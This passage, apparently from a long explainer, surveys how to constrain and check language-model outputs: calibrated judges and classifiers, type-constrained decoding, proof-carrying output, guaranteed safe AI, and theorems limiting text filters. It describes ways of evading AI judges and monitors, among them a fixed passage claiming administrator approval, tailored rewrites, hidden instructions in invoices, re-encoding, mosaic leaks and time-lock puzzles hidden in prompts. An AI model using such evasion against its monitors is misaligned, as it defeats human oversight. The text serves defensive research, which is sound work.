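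In biology, the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost every question at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier led to about 85% fewer biology requests being passed to a weaker model. It achieved this by learning finer distinctions. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have let more harmless questions through, but along with more dangerous ones.

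Some distinctions depend on facts that aren't in the text. An authorised security tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request, and Anthropic notes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The request has the same likelihood ratio in both cases, so a classifier that reads only the request can't separate them. Anthropic therefore verifies certain users and gives them fewer restrictions. Similarly, a judge for rule C can't tell from an email whether the company's outside accountant counts as an outsider, but the developer can supply a list.

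A model can also act as its own judge. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's answers with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count violations that both missed. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it is too late to stop a chat reply, though it can still stop an email that hasn't been sent.

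These figures apply only to text that a classifier reads. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' exchanges, so they could not catch any harmful text in them.

### Why calibration does not stop an attacker

Calibration assumes that future violations resemble past ones, but an attacker has an incentive to make them different. In Ray's model, the attacker knows the judge and its threshold and can change a limited amount of the text that the judge reads, but not the action. The bound given earlier, δ + Hη, adds the attacker's largest possible effect on the miss rate, η, to the calibrated risk, δ, once for each of the H steps, so the same η weakens the guarantee more for longer tasks.

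A developer can restore the original bound by calibrating each step to δ/H − η. A 5% risk over ten steps allows 0.5% per step. If the developer could prove that η is at most 0.3%, the target would be 0.2%, and calibration would require at least 499 known violations. If η is 0.5% or more, no positive target remains and the procedure blocks everything. Ray's fixed passage, which claimed that an administrator had already approved the request, raised the miss rates of eight judges by at least 20 percentage points, at least 40 times the 0.5% allowed per step.

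Attackers can also tailor their text to the judge. In the curated test, Ray calibrated the 3B judge to a 10% target, and it missed 3.7% of ordinary violations but 88.9% with the most effective tested addition. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed slightly fewer violations with the single fixed passage than without it, though the change was not significant. But in a smaller test that picked the best of several rewrites, Opus 4.5 missed 28 percentage points more of the violations it had previously flagged.

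A stricter threshold may not help, because disguising violations worsens the error frontier. If a leaked medical record is disguised well enough to score the same as a harmless confirmation, the likelihood ratio at that score moves towards 1. If attackers can make violations score like every kind of compliant email, the only threshold that catches all violations also blocks all email. Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps against similar attacks, but attackers can look for different ones.

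### Layers and the attacker's costs

Developers of layered classifiers accept that attackers will sometimes get through. Anthropic thinks preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible and aims to make successful ones require a lot of effort to find. It combines classifiers with safety training, access controls and later analysis of recorded conversations, so that an attacker has to defeat several defences and may be caught afterwards.

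A second judge helps less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations, and the software blocks an email if either one flags it. The pair misses 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same emails. In a small test by Ray, the same rewrite got past both a larger and a smaller judge for 41% of the violations, so judges' errors can overlap heavily under attack. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together also stopped more recorded jailbreaks than either did alone.

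There is fairly strong evidence that classifiers make attacks harder. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the first-generation system, taking an average of 27 hours for each. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none for the final system, though they found one high-risk vulnerability in it after 30 hours. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one kind of disguise and to 49% with another.

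Real attackers may face obstacles that participants in the 2025 public test did not. An automatic grader told participants right away whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Someone trying to build a weapon has no such grader, and a company that notices repeated blocked requests can investigate the account or retrain the classifier.

These arguments apply less well to rule C. Building a weapon takes many correct answers, so a jailbreak that works for one question does limited damage, and it makes sense to count only universal jailbreaks. But a single email containing the neighbour's medical history breaks rule C. The attacker doesn't need the model to reason well about science, and knows the attack worked when the email arrives. The same hidden instruction may then work against every company that uses the same assistant and judge, until someone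 detects it.

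## Checking meaning with types, program analysis and proofs

A judge can only estimate whether an output has a semantic property. To guarantee the property, a developer needs a sound checker, which accepts an output only when it can establish that the property holds. To stay sound, the checker must also reject good outputs that it can't verify. For most properties of what programs do, some of these false rejections are mathematically unavoidable.

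Compilers have long used type checkers, which reject a program unless they can confirm that every operation receives values of the right type, such as a number or a piece of text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) includes a function that looks for the largest divisor of n below n by trying n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 1. For any n above 1 it finds one, because 1 divides every whole number. TypeScript's checker still rejects the function, because no code after the loop returns a result if the loop finds no divisor. The checker doesn't establish that the loop will find one, so it rejects the function even in a program that uses it only with numbers above 1 and would run correctly.

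### Grammatical tokens that lead only to errors

Constrained decoding can enforce type rules as well as grammar. In another example from Mündler and colleagues, a model writing a TypeScript function has stored a number in a variable called `num`. It then writes `parseInt(num`, the start of a call to a function that accepts only text.

| Possible continuation | Grammar | Types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
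| `;` | rejects | rejects | The call is unfinished |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | Nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is a number, so the program can't call it |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | It converts the number to text |

CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`. The comma is grammatical, but it fixes the first argument as a number, so every completion is ill-typed. A decoder that enforces types therefore has to reject the comma itself.

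The decoder has to determine whether any continuation of `num` would produce text, which an ordinary type checker can't do because it checks only finished programs. Mündler and colleagues treat the problem as a search through a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the operation `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to "text", so the decoder permits a full stop after `num`.

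In code generated by six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, 94% of compilation errors came from failed type checks. When the models wrote new programs, enforcing types removed 75.3% of compilation errors on one benchmark and 52.1% on another, while perfect enforcement of grammar would have removed 9.0% and 4.9%.

The effect on correctness was much smaller. The share of new programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms, because a well-typed program can still compute the wrong thing. The gain was 37% when models repaired code that didn't compile. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models in the same family made fewer type errors, so current models probably have less to gain on tasks this simple.

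Type enforcement made generation 39% to 52% slower. The decoder limits the slowdown by checking only the token the model picks and trying another if that one fails. With the smallest model, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step, as a grammar mask does, exceeded the five-minute limit on every task.

Some errors remained because the guarantee covers only finished programs. In one case, the decoder stopped CodeLlama from using a sorting operation that numbers don't have. The model used `.toString` instead and then kept adding text operations until it reached the output length limit.

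### Conditions that developers can program

Mündler and colleagues built their decoder for one property, whereas ChopChop lets the developer supply the property as a grammar and one or more pruners. A pruner is a function that takes a set of possible programs and removes those that break a rule.

The request for a sum of odd integers with an even total shows how it works. Suppose the model has written `1+2` and its two most probable next tokens are `+` and `2`. ChopChop tests each one in four steps:

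1. It lists the ways to read the text so far. The last number may be complete or may continue.
2. It builds a finite description of every program that could follow, even if there are infinitely many.
3. It applies the pruners, here one for odd numbers and one for even totals.
4. It permits the token if any program is left.

In `1+2+`, the number 2 is complete and even, so no valid completion is left and ChopChop rejects the second `+`. It permits another `2` in that position, because the model could still write `1+221`.

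Nagy and colleagues tested ChopChop on two tasks: rewriting a formula as an equivalent one and writing TypeScript that compiles. They used three models of 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, at five temperatures.

| Method | Equivalent formulas (of 150 runs) | Programs that compile (of 1,080 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26 | 781 |
| Grammar only | 39 | 651 |
| ChopChop | 124 | 932 |
| Type-constrained decoder of Mündler and colleagues | not applicable | 1,035 |

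The grammar alone lowered the number of TypeScript programs that compiled, probably because it covered only a fragment of the language and ruled out valid code. The specialised type decoder did best, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to the larger fragment it supports.

Matching a grammar guarantees little about what the output means. One model, asked for a formula, wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the grammar accepted the sentence as a series of function calls. ChopChop rejects it because the words don't refer to anything in the original formula.

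ChopChop's type pruner is deliberately approximate. It keeps every well-typed program but also lets some ill-typed beginnings through. The guarantee still holds because ChopChop runs a sound check on the finished program before returning it. The checks during generation only keep the model from continuing with text that is bound to fail.

ChopChop's checks can't always keep an earlier mistake from spoiling a program. In one program generated under the grammar alone, the model declared a variable as constant and changed its value several lines later. ChopChop would block the change but leave the declaration, and models in that position often fill the remaining space with useless code. The checks added 49 to 564 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama-13B takes about 81 milliseconds to generate a token without them.

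### Safety conditions that depend on values

A variable's type doesn't show whether its value is zero. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C program that requests memory and stores the result of `16 / num` there. The program has two errors that the model can't repair by writing more code after them. The request may fail, which leaves no valid address to write to, and `num` may be zero.

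AGDecode looks for such errors with an attribute grammar, which attaches facts to each part of a program and has rules for passing them between parts. For instance, a test that `num` is not zero adds a fact that applies to the code after it. AGDecode translates the program into logical constraints, with holes for the parts the model hasn't written yet, and uses a solver to check whether at least one way of filling the holes is safe. In one run, the model began a function by asserting that the list `arr` exists. When Maghera and colleagues removed that line, AGDecode no longer let the model read from the list.

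The solver doesn't always finish within its five-second limit. With CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks, between 21.7% and 25.4% of checks timed out. After a timeout, the developer can have AGDecode reject the token, which is sound but blocks good code, or accept it and hope that a later check settles the question. The experiments used the second option. Checks that confirmed a safe continuation took a median of one to two seconds, far too slow to run after every token. Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the end of each statement instead, because whole statements are easier to check than code with an unfinished name, which could still become many different expressions.

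AGDecode can express more than a type system, but there is little evidence yet of how much it helps. Maghera and colleagues show individual outputs but do not report how many errors the model made with and without AGDecode. AGDecode also lacks a full model of memory, so it can't guarantee that a C program is free of memory errors.

### Rules for a robot's actions

A robot plan has a simpler structure than a program, so rules about its meaning take less computation to enforce. Meta-Ctrl treats each complete action, such as opening the dishwasher, as a single symbol. One automaton checks the spelling of actions token by token, and another reads only the action symbols and tracks facts such as which doors are open and what the robot is holding. A single automaton for both jobs would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory on a typical task. Using two automata reduces this to 57,000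 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

Meta-Ctrl also weights each token by an estimate of the probability that the plan will end up valid. The estimate approximates h, the quantity in the exact correction for masking, so the weighting steers the model away from valid but improbable plans.

Llama 3.1 8B completed none of 100 household tasks by itself, and only 1% of its plans ran to the end. With Meta-Ctrl, every plan ran to the end and 47% achieved the goal. On another benchmark, which used the closely related Llama 3 8B, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of plans that achieved their goal from 21.3% to 90.4%. Much of this gain comes from the rules, since a search through the automaton with no language model reached 83.8%.

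*Meta-Ctrl* also reports 60 trials with a real robot arm. All 60 plans were valid, compared with three from the unconstrained model, but the robot carried out only 51 of them. The other nine failed because the robot misidentified an object or lost its grip. The guarantee applies to the robot's estimate of its state, so it depends on correct readings, as a shield's guarantee does.

### Output that comes with a proof

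In proof-carrying output, a model returns its answer with a formal proof that the answer has a stated property, and a separate program checks the proof.

Suppose the email assistant writes a small program that splits any invoice into instalments. The developer states that no instalment exceeds 500 and that the instalments add up to the invoice. The program pays 500 for as long as more than 500 remains, and then pays the rest. To prove that the total is right, the model shows that the amount paid plus the amount remaining always equals the invoice. This is true at the start, when nothing has been paid, and it stays true because each instalment adds to the amount paid exactly what it subtracts from the amount remaining. At the end nothing remains, so the amount paid equals the invoice. The proof covers every invoice, not just the ones someone tested.

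Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, because the checker only confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People therefore don't have to understand the proof or trust whoever produced it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a striking example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). He released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification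 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Anyone who distrusts both Alpöge and Claude can run a separate check, as Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, did when he confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

### Verified policies for agents

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to action monitors. A developer states a rule in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies each action. The model also writes formal conditions for what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. VeriGuard looks for ambiguities, runs tests, and then has a verification program try to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

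No attack succeeded against VeriGuard in tests with four models and four types of attack, but the proof was not the reason. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, attack success reached zero before the verification stage. A language model that judged each action without verification also reduced successful attacks to zero. VeriGuard's advantage over this judge was that agents completed more tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4, they completed 85.1% under VeriGuard and 68.3% under the judge.

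The proof also covers only part of the decision, because while the agent works, another language model reads its text and extracts the values the function needs. In an example from VeriGuard's own prompt, the text asks for an email to one person by address and to another by name only, but the extracted list contains addresses for both, so the model has guessed one. A verified function that permits only company addresses would then correctly check an address that may not be the real recipient's.

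### Mistakes in the specification

After a proof has passed, people must still trust the checker, the formal statement, and the match between that statement and what they meant. Using independent checkers can reduce the risk from a bug in any one checker. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is fairly safe to trust, because it fits in a sentence and mathematicians have studied it for over 150 years.

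A developer's statement has had no such scrutiny. The statement about instalments leaves out dates, so a program could break rule B by splitting an invoice of 1,200 into three payments of 400 on the same day, and its proof would still be valid.

Several of these systems provide evidence of such gaps:

- VeriGuard's first-draft policies let an average of about 10% of attacks through, before the checks for ambiguity and the tests. On a benchmark of rules for web agents, the finished policies missed up to 1% of violations, and between 5% and 9% of the actions they blocked were permitted.
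- Meta-Ctrl's rules for one simulator rejected 17% of the plans that the benchmark itself gives as correct. The task descriptions there contained only 24% of the conditions that actions depend on, compared with 82% in a simulator where Meta-Ctrl did much better.
- Nagy and colleagues read the 600 formulas generated without ChopChop and found eight that a person could call equivalent although the rewrite rules couldn't prove it.

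Miculicich and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on a person confirming that the formal conditions express the intended rule. This is manageable for a spending cap, but for rule C the person would need a formal definition of personal data, which the developer lacked.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what each output would cause. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model serves the same purpose as a shield's abstraction, on a far larger scale.

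Their main argument for the programme is that testing can't rule out failures that nobody has found. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

They acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so defining harm requires a very detailed world model. Forbidding advice that the system believes to be harmful would avoid this, but it requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system optimises for it, and can then stop tracking it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

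Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

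Dickson considers proofs about harm even further out of reach. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation is no easier, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

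*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the programme, argues that the model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting its exact value. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a more cautious system. A reader's comment published with Dickson's essay says that the original proposal was narrower than the one Dickson attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires a list of those pathogens but doesn't require simulating bodies.

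The reply answers the demand for exact models well, but a cautious model with a broad enough abstraction can leave a shield with no safe action at all. Small errors in the model also add up, as small failure rates do over repeated use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof relative to it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, a bound that falls towards zero as n grows.

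Caution about physics doesn't define harm either. It is more promising to prove a narrower property that is sufficient for safety. For rule C, the developer could require every email to an outsider to follow a fixed template, with spaces only for an amount, a date and an invoice number taken from the company's records. A short program can check this exactly, and no such email can describe the neighbour's operation. But the template also prevents the assistant from answering the plumber's questions.

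### What a manipulated model can still do

A hidden instruction in an invoice can control everything the model writes, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false proof. The checker only tests whether each step follows from a fixed rule, so a false claim that an administrator has approved the proof has no effect, though it may convince a judge. An attack that gets past a judge 1% of the time will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts, but a sound checker rejects every false proof, however many the model submits.

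The attacker's best option is to have the model prove something true that doesn't prevent the attack. The statement about instalments doesn't specify the recipient, so a manipulated model could write a program that pays the attacker in instalments of at most 500 that add up to the invoice, and attach a valid proof.

Even without an attacker, a model's output can pass a check and still fail at its task. When Llama 3 8B was constrained only by the grammar of robot plans, 97.3% of its plans ran without error but just 1.4% achieved their goal, because it tended to write the shortest plan that the grammar accepted. An attacker can look for such gaps in the checks, and a developer who closes one may leave others open.

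The developer should therefore write the statement before the model reads any untrusted text, and reject proofs that add assumptions. Facts such as the recipient's account number should come from records that the model can't edit. If the system accepts code whenever the solver runs out of time, as AGDecode did in its experiments, an attacker can get past the check by making the code hard to analyse. Rejecting such code keeps the check sound, but the attacker can then use the same trick to block legitimate work.

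## Mathematical limits on filtering text by its meaning

Better engineering can reduce false rejections by type checkers and solvers, but for some properties of meaning, no filter can avoid both misses and false blocks. Researchers have proved several such limits under different assumptions, so a developer has to check which assumptions fit the product before drawing conclusions.

### Decidable and undecidable policies

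A policy, here meaning a set of forbidden outputs, is decidable if some computer program can take any text, always finish, and correctly determine whether it is forbidden. The program may use as much time and memory as it needs. A ban on the word "refund" is decidable because a program can search the text for it.

Under an undecidable policy, each text is still either forbidden or permitted, and a program may classify many texts correctly. But every program that always finishes misclassifies some texts.

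The halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, is the standard example of an undecidable problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program stops when given its own text as input. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its input, then runs forever if the checker returns "stops" and stops if the checker returns "runs forever". When this second program is given its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

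### When a perfect filter exists

Amer and colleagues work out when a filter can be both sound and permissive. They treat a model as a program that turns a prompt and some random numbers into an output. They call the model full if every finite text is the output for at least one combination of prompt and random numbers. The filter is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always finishes by passing or blocking the output. For a full model, a sound and permissive filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

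Half of the proof is that if the policy is decidable, the filter can run the program that decides it and block whatever that program classifies as forbidden.

The other half turns a perfect filter into a program that decides the policy. The filter needs a prompt as well as an output, and it only has to be right about outputs that the model could produce for that prompt. The program therefore has to find a suitable prompt:

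1. Take any text.
2. Try all combinations of prompt and random numbers in a fixed order, running the model on each, until it produces the text. This search always ends because the model is full.
3. Run the filter on the text together with the prompt from step 2.
4. Return "forbidden" if the filter blocks the text and "permitted" if it passes it.

The text is a genuine output for that prompt, so a perfect filter classifies it correctly, and the four steps decide the policy. Therefore, if no program can decide the policy, no perfect filter can exist. The search could take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that it eventually finish.

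The same procedure shows that every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. If a filter were wrong on only finitely many texts, adding a list of those texts with the right answers would produce a program that is always correct, which is impossible for such a policy. A sound filter never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. By the same reasoning, a permissive filter passes infinitely many forbidden outputs.

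A language model used as a judge has the same limit, because it is also a program. Adding randomness, such as a vote among several readings, doesn't remove the limit. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, any randomised filter that always finishes is wrong at least half the time on some output. They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can always tell from a filter's code whether the filter is sound. People can still prove that particular filters are sound, and the proof is trivial for a filter that blocks everything.

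### From form to effect

The theorem rules out a perfect filter for some policies but not others. Amer and colleagues go through policies that depend more and more on things other than the text's form.

| What the policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a banned phrase | Yes | A finite automaton can find the phrase in one pass |
| Text with unbalanced brackets | Yes | A parser with a stack can match the brackets |
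| False sentences about adding whole numbers | Yes | An algorithm has existed since 1929 |
| False sentences about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| Programs that would perform a listed harmful action | No | The halting problem |
| Messages that would lead an idealised reader to a harmful action | No | Such a reader can carry out any program |

The change in the middle of the table occurs when sentences can combine addition and multiplication, which lets them express questions as hard as any that can be posed to a computer. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, those axioms cannot prove or disprove every such sentence. No program can therefore list all the true sentences and no false ones. This rules out a perfect filter for false sentences, because a program could produce that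 list by running every sentence through the filter and keeping those that passed.

A filter could pass only sentences that come with a machine-checked proof. If the axioms are true, this filter is sound, but it blocks infinitely many true sentences that have no proof from those axioms. Building the restriction into the model has the same problem. Amer and colleagues show that a model that produces only true sentences of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones.

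This result doesn't explain why a filter might pass the false statement that the plumber's invoice is paid. That statement is easy to check against the bank's records, and more computing power wouldn't help a filter that lacks them.

### Predicting what a program will do

Suppose the email assistant can also write scripts, and the developer forbids any script that would ever delete the customer records. A filter that could classify every script from its text would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether some program P stops when it receives its own text, a programmer would write a two-step script:

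1. Simulate P on its own text, without affecting anything outside the simulation.
2. Delete the customer records.

The script reaches step 2 only if P stops, so the filter must block the script if P stops and pass it if P runs forever. The filter would therefore determine whether P stops. No program can do that for every P, so nobody can build the filter.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this argument to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none has. Glukhov and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, noting that a model that writes code can produce a description of any program. Rice's original theorem concerns the result a program returns, but a program can do damage without returning anything. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version about the sequence of actions a program performs. The script's second step can then be any forbidden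 behaviour. If doing nothing is itself forbidden, they swap the roles of forbidden and permitted programs.

Harmful scripts are easier to identify than safe ones. A computer could run every possible script for longer and longer and record each one that deletes the records, so every harmful script would eventually appear on the list. No such method can list all the safe scripts, because a script that has done nothing wrong for a year might still delete the records tomorrow. Running scripts in a test environment can therefore expose a harmful one but cannot confirm that every safe script is safe.

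Developers can avoid the problem by restricting the programs. If every script must finish within a number of steps that the filter can calculate from the script's text, the filter can run each script in isolation for that long and observe what it does. A rule that covers only a script's first thousand steps is decidable for the same reason. Restrictions on layout or style don't help if the permitted scripts can still compute anything a computer can.

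### Stopping a harmful action as it happens

An action monitor can enforce the ban on deletion perfectly, even though no filter can predict from the text which scripts will break it. If P runs forever, the two-step script never requests the deletion, and if P stops, the monitor blocks the request. The monitor only has to compare each requested action with a list, so it doesn't need to determine whether P will stop.

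This again requires the monitor to cover every action. Amer and colleagues conclude that, where exact enforcement matters, developers should favour controlling actions at the system boundary over judging the text that requests them. However, a monitor that waits for the deletion request may stop the script after it has moved half the files, leaving the work unfinished.

The advantage also disappears when the harmful action is the delivery of a text. The monitor can detect that the assistant is about to send an email, but whether the email is forbidden depends on its contents. The monitor then has to classify the text before delivery, as a filter would. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can be exact if the policy on texts is undecidable. If the text is a script for another computer, a second monitor on that computer can still block the deletion.

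### An idealised reader

Text can also cause harm through the person or machine that reads it. Amer and colleagues call a recipient instructable if, for every program, some message makes it run that program exactly, given unlimited time and memory. A message to such a recipient could contain the two-step script, so no filter can always tell which messages will lead to harm.

A computer that runs whatever code it receives comes close to this description, but people don't, and Amer and colleagues say explicitly that they have not proved anything about persuasion. An agent that sometimes obeys instructions in a document doesn't qualify either, because it won't carry out every program faithfully. The theorem also doesn't show that rule C is undecidable, because it covers only exactly defined policies and rule C isn't exactly defined.

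### Bounded outputs and average errors

Every real product limits the length of its outputs, so its model is not full and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a filter could in principle be exact by looking up the right verdict for each one in a table.

A lookup table that classifies every text up to a given length would be far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^5,100 sequences of 1,000 tokens. If the policy is undecidable, there is also no algorithm that can take any length limit and produce a correct filter for texts up to that length, because anyone could then classify any text by producing the filter for its length. A particular product might still have an exact filter that is small and takes little compute to run, but the theorem neither guarantees this nor rules it out.

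The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error rate. For any distribution of a model's outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of them. A filter that stores the correct verdict for each text in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. It would still block infinitely many permitted texts, but the model would hardly ever produce them.

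Such a filter exists for every policy, but someone would have to supply the correct verdicts, and no single algorithm can supply them for every finite set if the policy is undecidable. The low error rate also holds only for the distribution that the developer assumed. Measured error rates of real classifiers therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorem. Amer and colleagues recommend writing a policy that depends on meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and a specified adversary.

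They also warn that false blocks can cause harm. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that someone needs to recognise a vulnerability. They offer this as a possibility, without evidence that any particular filter has done it, but it is a good reason to count the harm from blocked outputs as well as from those that get through.

### Meaning that survives re-encoding

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does cover outputs of limited length. Encrypting a text doesn't change its meaning for someone who can decrypt it, so a policy that forbids a text because of its meaning should also forbid every encoded version that the recipient can decode.

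Suppose the model can apply any reversible re-encoding, and the filter has no information about which ones the recipient can undo. One permitted email says "The boiler is working again", and one forbidden email is about the neighbour's operation. Some reversible code swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. A recipient who knows the code would read the boiler email as news of the operation. A filter that must never miss a violation can't rule this out, so it has to block the boiler email. The same argument applies to every other permitted email, so the filter has to permit everything or forbid everything.

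This is consistent with the existence of exact filters for outputs of limited length, because Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of texts, whereas this policy depends on what the recipient can decode. The boiler email is the same whether or not the recipient has the code, so a filter that reads only the email couldn't enforce this policy even with unlimited computing power.

The argument also depends on how well a model can follow instructions to re-encode text. In 2023, models often made mistakes when doing this, but Glukhov and colleagues noted that a model with a code interpreter could do it accurately. A filter that also reads the model's instructions may find the encoding there, and they accept that their strict result doesn't cover such combined checks. Text in an encoding agreed on somewhere the filter can't observe would still get past it.

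The result is also about guarantees. A filter that passes an email about a boiler will nearly always be right, because most people who receive one have no secret code. A developer who accepts a small miss rate doesn't have to block all email, but a plain sentence is much more likely to hide a code when an attacker wrote the instructions.

### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

A filter can classify every output correctly and still fail to protect the information. Suppose rule C forbids only health information about an identifiable person. On Monday, the assistant emails the plumber that one customer in the building is in hospital. On Wednesday, it writes in another email that everyone in the building is at home this week except the tenant of flat four. Neither email alone reveals an identifiable person's health, so a perfect check on single emails passes both, but anyone who has read both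 can work out that the tenant of flat four is in hospital.

Glukhov and colleagues call requests designed to collect such pieces "mosaic prompts". A more accurate check on each email wouldn't help, because both verdicts are already correct and only the two emails together create the violation. A check that remembers Monday's email could catch the problem on Wednesday, but the pieces may come from separate conversations, different accounts or another company's model. The recipient may also have known one of them already.

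Even a system with only two permitted outputs can reveal information. Each choice between them can carry one bit, as the choice between a Tuesday and a Wednesday appointment did when it depended on whether the neighbour was in hospital. With enough answers, those bits could spell out any text. Strictly speaking, only a system that always gives the same output reveals nothing through its choice.

Leaking information this way is slow. At eight bits per character, a medical record of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 answers, so limiting the number of requests would make a leak much harder, and logging them would make it easier to notice. The attacker also needs to know how to combine the pieces. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has supplied every part of every forbidden text, but the letters are no use to someone who doesn't already know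 the text.

They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and controlling access to the information itself. If the process that writes to the plumber can't open the neighbour's medical file, its emails can't reveal the file's contents, whole or in pieces. They also suggest limiting inputs and outputs to approved templates, though someone would still have to check what the templates reveal in combination.

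### Filters that are much faster than the model

Developers usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference can itself be a weakness. The main theorem states that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are some models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

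The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of work. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The key to the message is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the result of squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't have p and q has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't speed this up. The creator can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

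For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares repeatedly modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. The shortcut saves little with such small numbers, but with very large primes and a large t, the creator needs only seconds to compute what takes a solver days.

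Ball and colleagues start with any model and construct a second one that behaves the same way on nearly all innocent prompts. The second model also checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle, and if it finds one, it solves it and answers the request locked inside. The attacker hides the puzzle in the random choices made in writing an ordinary-looking prompt. Those choices look like any others to a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can identify prompts that contain a locked request only slightly better than by guessing.

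The theorem depends on several conditions:

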